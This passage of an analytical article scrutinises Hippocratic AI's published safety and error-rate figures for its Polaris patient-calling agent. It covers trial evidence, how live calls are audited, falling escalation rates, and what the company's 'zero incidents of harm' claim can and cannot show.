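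OpenAI funded that study, and several OpenAI employees co-wrote it. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days, losing contact with only 90. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with no effect.

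Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 27 hospitalizations and six deaths to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. Hippocratic AI makes enough calls for a study of that size.

### What does the 99.90% cover?

The 99.90% correct-advice rate for Polaris 4, which is said to cover all connected calls, probably comes from live use. In their 2026 report, Mukherjee and colleagues say the clinical error rates come from "retrospective audits of live patient calls". They don't say how many calls reviewers audited or how they chose them.

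Clinicians probably didn't review every call. At five minutes each, reviewing 10 million calls would take about 400 people a year. The rate may come from a sample, or reviewers may have checked only suspicious calls and assumed that the rest were correct. A random sample would be much stronger evidence.

Automated raters score every call on qualities such as tone, coherence, empathy and adherence to policy, but the list doesn't include medical correctness. Parikh (2026), Hippocratic AI's chief product officer, writes in *Why a Frontier Model Isn't Enough* that a language model asked to judge whether another one made a mistake faces the same problem as the original model and so "has the same error rate". The company instead gives its checking models narrow yes-or-no questions, or more time to think. This should work well for catching a wrong dose, but probably less well for catching a question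 that the agent should have asked but didn't.

Mukherjee and colleagues say the retrospective reviews lead to changes in the system, but don't say how many incidents they found.

Hippocratic AI tells customers that more than 200 million live interactions "confirm that field performance matches simulated safety testing". The best published support for this claim concerns Polaris 3, which made harmless errors in 0.55% of test calls. The 2026 report gives a rate of 0.5% for connected calls in June 2025. The two figures agree well if they are separate measurements, but the second could be the test result with its last digit dropped.

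Any such rate also depends on what reviewers count as correct. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a general-purpose language model look for unsafe prescriptions in the records of 277 real patients in England. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but an expert clinician judged its whole answer correct, including the proposed remedy, for only 46.9% of the 277.

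One patient was meant to take 3.75 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure medicine. No single tablet provides that dose, so the patient was taking a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model flagged these as duplicates and recommended stopping the smaller one. Of the 178 failures, 86% were errors of context like this one and 14% were factual errors. The clinician judged that about 8% could cause moderate or severe harm if someone followed the advice without checking it.

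The NHS task was harder than most of the care agent's work, so the 46.9% doesn't indicate how often Polaris is right. But the study's three levels of grading show that a system can look perfect by one standard and mediocre by another. Normand and colleagues also published 45 descriptions of failures, so readers can judge the grading themselves.

### Why did escalations fall?

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the care agent escalated far fewer calls after Polaris 4 replaced Polaris 3:

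| | Polaris 3 | Polaris 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All escalations | 3.40% | 0.77% |
| Immediate transfers to a human | 1.22% | 0.26% |
| Escalation errors | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Medication errors | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Lab and vital-sign errors | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The escalation rates are from June and August 2025. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the fall to better follow-up questions, which let the agent rule out false alarms. For example, a patient who feels dizzy may need a nurse at once, or may just have stood up too quickly. But the rate could also have fallen because the agent missed more patients who needed help. The lower error rate is evidence against this, but the report doesn't define an escalation error.

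If the error rates are per call, Polaris 3 made 340 escalations and 32 escalation errors per 10,000 calls, while Polaris 4 made 77 escalations and seven errors. Escalations fell by 263, far more than Polaris 3's 32 errors. So if most of the eliminated escalations were false alarms, the company can't have been counting false alarms as errors.

The errors may instead be missed escalations. In that case, even if every escalation was justified, Polaris 4 missed seven of the 84 patients who needed one, or about one in 12. For Polaris 3, the figure is 32 of 372, also about one in 12. The agent may have been no better at recognizing these patients, and the August calls may have included fewer of them. A shift toward routine scheduling could have this effect, since patients mention symptoms in only 2.74% of scheduling calls.

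The company classified all of Polaris 4's errors as harmless, so presumably none was a missed emergency. Parikh calls it "a safety event" when an agent misses a sign that a call needs escalation, and gives the example of a patient who asked for a neurology appointment after being struck by lightning. An agent that just booked the appointment and ended the call would have failed badly.

*Polaris 5.0*, Hippocratic AI's page promoting the successor to Polaris 4, gives Polaris 4 scores of 95.56% for clinical escalation and 87.19% for drug safety. These scores imply error rates of 4.44% and 12.81%, much higher than the 0.07% and 0.01% in the 2026 report. The most likely explanation is that the lower scores come from difficult cases, while most live calls contain nothing dangerous for the system to miss.

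Suppose patients mention symptoms in 2.74% of all calls and the agent mishandles 4.44% of those:

2.74% × 4.44% ≈ 0.12% of all calls

That is close to the reported 0.07%, yet the agent would fail about one in 23 patients with symptoms. A hospital should ask for the error rate among patients who reported a symptom. Hussein goes further and argues for "non-compensatory safety gates", under which a missed warning sign could block deployment no matter how good the agent's average performance was.

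### Audits of live calls

The company's best-described audit of live calls checked the forms that the agent fills in during a call, with details such as phone numbers and answers to health questions. Human experts rechecked every field in a random sample of 2.5% of live calls, designed to cover different uses and call lengths. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields, and made at least one correction in 0.58% and 0.44% of the calls.

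Clinicians could audit medical advice in the same way. A 2.5% sample of 10 million calls would be 250,000 calls, nearly as many as in the whole RWE-LLM study.

Appointments are easier to check because the booking either exists or doesn't. In thousands of audited scheduling interactions, the agent told patients about nonexistent bookings 0.49% of the time. A program that checks bookings during the call reduced this to 0.13%. Mukherjee and colleagues say a later check caught the rest within minutes, so staff could phone the patients back.

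Such small rates matter when a system makes many calls. In the talk *200 Million Patient Interactions Later*, Muppalla (2026), the company's vice president of engineering, explains that at 10,000 scheduling calls a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 wrong appointments daily. By the same arithmetic, a 0.13% rate would leave 13 patients a day depending on the later check.

*Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) describes a third audit, in which clinicians reviewed 2,778 live calls to evaluate the new version's speech recognition. It reports that misheard medicines or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls. This evidence is valuable because clinicians playing patients may not reproduce the accents, illnesses and background noise of live calls.

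If the agent misheard something important in over 1% of calls, as the earlier figure suggests, it is hard to explain why it gave wrong advice in only 0.10%. It may have corrected most mishearings by asking patients to repeat or confirm what they said. But reviewers working only from transcripts would also miss some of these errors, because the transcript would contain the wrong word and the agent's reply would seem to fit.

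### "Zero incidents of harm"

On its home page in November 2026, Hippocratic AI claimed more than 323 million patient interactions, zero incidents of harm "since inception" and more than 31,000 patients "escalated appropriately to nursing care".

The escalations amount to about 0.01% of interactions, about 80 times lower than the 0.77% in the 2026 report. Most of the gap probably comes from counting interactions rather than calls. The report's abstract counts over 115 million interactions but only a little over 10 million real patient calls. At that ratio, 323 million interactions would be about 28 million calls, and 31,000 escalations would be 0.11% of those calls.

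Different definitions could explain the rest of the discrepancy. The 0.77% includes calls marked for review within 24 hours, while immediate transfers were 0.26%. Many calls may also never have connected. In a campaign to deliver mammogram results at WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the agent reached 46% of patients. If 46% of the 28 million calls connected and 0.26% of those led to an immediate transfer, there would be about 33,000 transfers, close to the company's figure. The numbers may therefore be consistent, but only if an interaction is much smaller than a conversation with a patient, and Muppalla called the first 200 million interactions "conversations".

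The claim of zero harm is harder to assess. Many of the patients are ill or have just left hospital, and some will get worse after a call whatever the agent says. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, about 0.34% of patients went to hospital or died within two weeks. At a tenth of that rate, about 3,400 patients would go to hospital or die after 10 million calls. "Zero incidents of harm" must mean that nobody attributed any such event to the agent.

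To attribute harm to a call, someone would have to suspect the call, find the recording and compare it with the patient's medical record. A patient who took the wrong dose might never mention the call to the emergency doctor. Muppalla did not define how the company looks for incidents, according to notes published with the talk. The wording of the safety claim also varies. Muppalla claimed zero "significant" safety incidents, which leaves room for minor ones.

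An error rate of 0.10% would mean wrong advice in 10,000 of every 10 million calls. Most of these errors were probably harmless, but the company would need to follow up with the patients to know that none caused harm.

High patient ratings, which average 8.95 out of 10 in the 2026 report, can't establish that the system is safe. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). They suggest that patients were content because they got the medicines they felt they needed.

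The system can also fail without giving wrong advice. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, the company's chief executive describes a hospice-related use in which the technology gave families less emotional support than they needed. The company now rules out hospice work, but the severity categories don't cover this kind of failure.

The claim could still be true, and nothing in the published data points to a hidden injury. But it is weak evidence of safety because the company has not shown that it would have found any injuries that occurred.

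### Who can check?

Critics were questioning the company before the preprint appeared. In early 2025, Telecare Aware's *Are Hippocratic AI and AI nurses the wave of the future* recommended Substack articles critical of its technology and claims. In one of them, published in *No Bots, Please*, Thomas Dinsmore called the company "Hypocritical AI" and remarked on its rise from stealth to a $1.5 billion valuation in 21 months. He credited a two-part investigation by Sergei Polevikov as his inspiration. Both men wrote before March 2025, so their articles can't have assessed the RWE-LLM results.

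In May 2026, Hippocratic AI published *Addressing Misinformation*, accusing unnamed blogs and social media posts of falsehoods about "our company, our customers, and our financials". This dispute can't establish how often the agent harms patients. Outsiders would need call recordings and patient outcomes to determine that.

Hospitals are in the best position to investigate because they hold their patients' records and could link calls to later admissions. Polaris 6 Ultra also gives them a portal where, according to Pennic, medical directors can see which risks the model flagged or deferred. WellSpan has studied 13 months of use, covering nearly two million conversations, but the results that Mukherjee and colleagues cite concern reach, workload and satisfaction rather than medical errors. WellSpan is also an investor in Hippocratic AI, as Dinsmore's list of the company's backers shows, so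 its judgment isn't fully independent.

Regulators could require more. Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. The law exempts administrative software, such as appointment scheduling, and some decision support for health professionals, but the second exemption does not cover advice given directly to patients.

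Calling the care agent "non-diagnostic" therefore doesn't settle its legal status. Booking a visit is plainly administrative, but it is less clear how the law treats an agent that asks a patient with diabetes about a blood sugar reading, explains whether the reading is concerning and decides whether to call a nurse.
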